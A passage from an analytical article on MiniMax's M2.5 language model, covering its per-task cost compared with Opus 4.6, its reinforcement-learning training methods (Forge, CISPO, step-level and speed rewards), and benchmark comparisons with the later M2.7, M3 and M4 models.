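| 3.38 million input tokens | $1.01 (at $0.30 per million) | $16.92 (at $5) | 6.0% |
| 0.14 million output tokens | $0.33 (at $2.40 per million) | $3.42 (at $25) | 9.6% |
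| Total | $1.34 | $20.34 | 6.6% |
| Every token priced as output | $8.45 | $88.00 | 9.6% |

Counting every token as output, as in the last row, makes M2.5's cost more than six times too high. The method gives 9.6% only because that is the ratio of the two output prices, so the figure doesn't confirm MiniMax's claim, though it appears to.

With the right split, M2.5 costs about a fifteenth as much as Opus 4.6 for the same number of tokens, so MiniMax's figure of a tenth may even understate the saving. That figure would be exact if Opus cost $13.40 per task, which would mean Opus used about a third fewer tokens than M2.5. This is plausible, and OpenHands' estimate of a thirteenth is in the same range. Both companies discount text that a model has recently read (caching), which would lower both bills. If the discounts are similar, M2.5 still costs between 6.0% and 9.6% as much as Opus for the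 same number of tokens.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of MiniMax's claims, that an hour of continuous work at 100 tokens per second costs $1. The output alone would cost $0.86, so the claim suits work that is mostly output, but most of the tokens agents use are input. M2.5 can complete 2.6 coding tasks of this size in an hour, which at $1.34 each would cost about $3.50 without caching.

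### How MiniMax trained M2.5

MiniMax credits the improvement largely to larger-scale reinforcement learning. According to mlabonne, the MiniMax engineer Olive Song said M2.5's training took about two months. The company describes four main components: a training system called Forge, an algorithm called CISPO, rewards for individual steps and a reward for finishing sooner.

**Forge** lets MiniMax train a model inside almost any scaffold. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes a gateway between the scaffold and the model. When an agent running in OpenCode is fixing a bug, it sends each request for the model's next move to the gateway, which passes it to the model and saves both the request and the reply. Once the attempt ends and the tests have run, the training software uses the saved steps to adjust the model. The scaffold needs no changes, so MiniMax could connect hundreds of types of scaffold.

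This should make a model depend less on any one scaffold, and the scores fit that. M2.1 scored 2.7 points lower in Droid than in Claude Code, while M2.5 scored only 0.5 points lower. MiniMax had presented both Droid and OpenCode as scaffolds unlike those in training, but *Forge* says the company trained its own OpenCode agent through this system. M2.5's result in OpenCode is therefore weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar software.

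Forge also made training cheaper. Many attempts at a task begin with the same text, and Forge processes the shared part once rather than once per attempt, which MiniMax says speeds up training by up to 40 times. The results are mathematically the same, so the model learns as much from each example as before, and MiniMax can train on more examples for the same money. A scheduling rule stops quick, easy tasks from crowding out slow ones. For example, with 1,000 attempts in the queue, the system might train only on finished attempts among the oldest 300.

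For search, MiniMax included context management in M2.5's training, so the model was trained with deleted histories. Earlier models had their histories deleted only when in use, and the sudden change hurt their performance. This training could explain part of M2.5's gain on BrowseComp, in addition to the new reset rule.

**CISPO** determines how much each token in an attempt changes the model. An older version of the model usually produced the attempt, so the algorithm computes a ratio *r*, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Common methods such as GRPO ignore a token in a successful attempt once *r* passes a limit, to prevent sudden large changes. CISPO keeps the token but caps its weight. Its contribution is

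min(*r*, 1 + ε) × *A* × ∇log π,

where ε sets the cap, *A* measures how much better the attempt went than usual, and ∇log π is the change to the model that would make the token more likely.

Suppose the probability of the word "wait", which a model uses to start correcting itself, rises from 1% to 3% during training, a ratio of 3. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO would drop the word from further updates on that attempt, while CISPO would keep it at a weight of 1.2. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which introduced CISPO, found that losing such rare but useful tokens was holding back training.

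Three published experiments test CISPO, none of them on M2.5. In *MiniMax-M1*, it matched a rival method, DAPO, on competition mathematics in half the training steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compared methods on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. CISPO levelled off at a much higher score than DAPO and did slightly better than a third method, GSPO.

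The third experiment is less favourable to CISPO and closer to M2.5's kind of work. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-step agent tasks such as online shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. They found that training collapsed under lenient limits like CISPO's but improved steadily when limits applied to a whole response. Their models had only about 4 billion parameters, and MiniMax may have other ways to keep training stable, so the result may not apply to M2.5. Still, CISPO's success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in agent work.

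CISPO can't explain much of the difference between M2.1 and M2.5 by itself. MiniMax wrote that it had "continued using" the algorithm, so it was not new to M2.5.

**The step-level rewards** are meant to help with long tasks, where failing the tests after 200 steps doesn't by itself show which step was wrong. MiniMax therefore penalises faults such as a badly formatted tool call or a mid-sentence switch of language as they occur, and rewards well-structured reasoning. It also credits each step only with the rewards that come after it, so that a good edit at step 150 isn't penalised for a formatting error at step 10.

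**The reward for finishing sooner** targets delays that don't show up in token counts. Raschka notes that two attempts can use similar numbers of tokens and still differ greatly in speed if one calls its tools one after another. M2.5's 27% drop in time and 5% drop in tokens fit that explanation, but faster servers could also account for them.

No published experiment isolates the effect of these four ingredients on M2.5. That would require retraining the model without one of them, such as the reward for speed, and comparing the two versions. MiniMax did run such comparisons for other decisions, and reports, for example, that deleting a model's earlier reasoning between steps lowered its scores on agent tasks. For M2.5's training, it published only the combined result, which also reflects the effects of new data and many more training environments.

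### M2.7, M3 and M4

M2.7 followed on 18 March 2026, five weeks after M2.5. It is the easiest later model to compare with M2.5 because the two are the same size and MiniMax put both in one table. M2.7's gains came mostly where M2.5 had been weak, with increases of 23.2 points on Finance Modeling Pro, 14.1 on RISE and 13.2 on NL2Repo. On MLE Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, its medal rate rose from 51.5% to 66.6%. It gained only 1.5 points on BrowseComp and 1.4 on Multi-SWE-Bench. Its 5.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench is less reliable because M2.5's score there probably came from the earlier setup.

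MiniMax released M3 on 1 June with a context window of up to a million tokens and the ability to read images and video. It scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 55.4% for M2.5 and 56.2% for M2.7. These scores are comparable if MiniMax kept the same setup, but M3's lead over M2.5 is only about 26 tasks, less than one and a half standard errors. M2.5 has no score to compare with M3's 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, because it was tested on version 2.0.

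M4, a much larger model, came out in December 2026. MiniMax reports that it has 2.74 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as M2.5, and that 66 billion are active for each token, about 7 times as many. MiniMax still trains with CISPO. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists an Intelligence Index of 47, on version 5.0.2 of the index. That score can't be compared directly with M2.5's 42, because the firm has replaced most of the tests since M2.5 was scored. The original M2's score of 61 isn't comparable with either, because it comes from a still older version.
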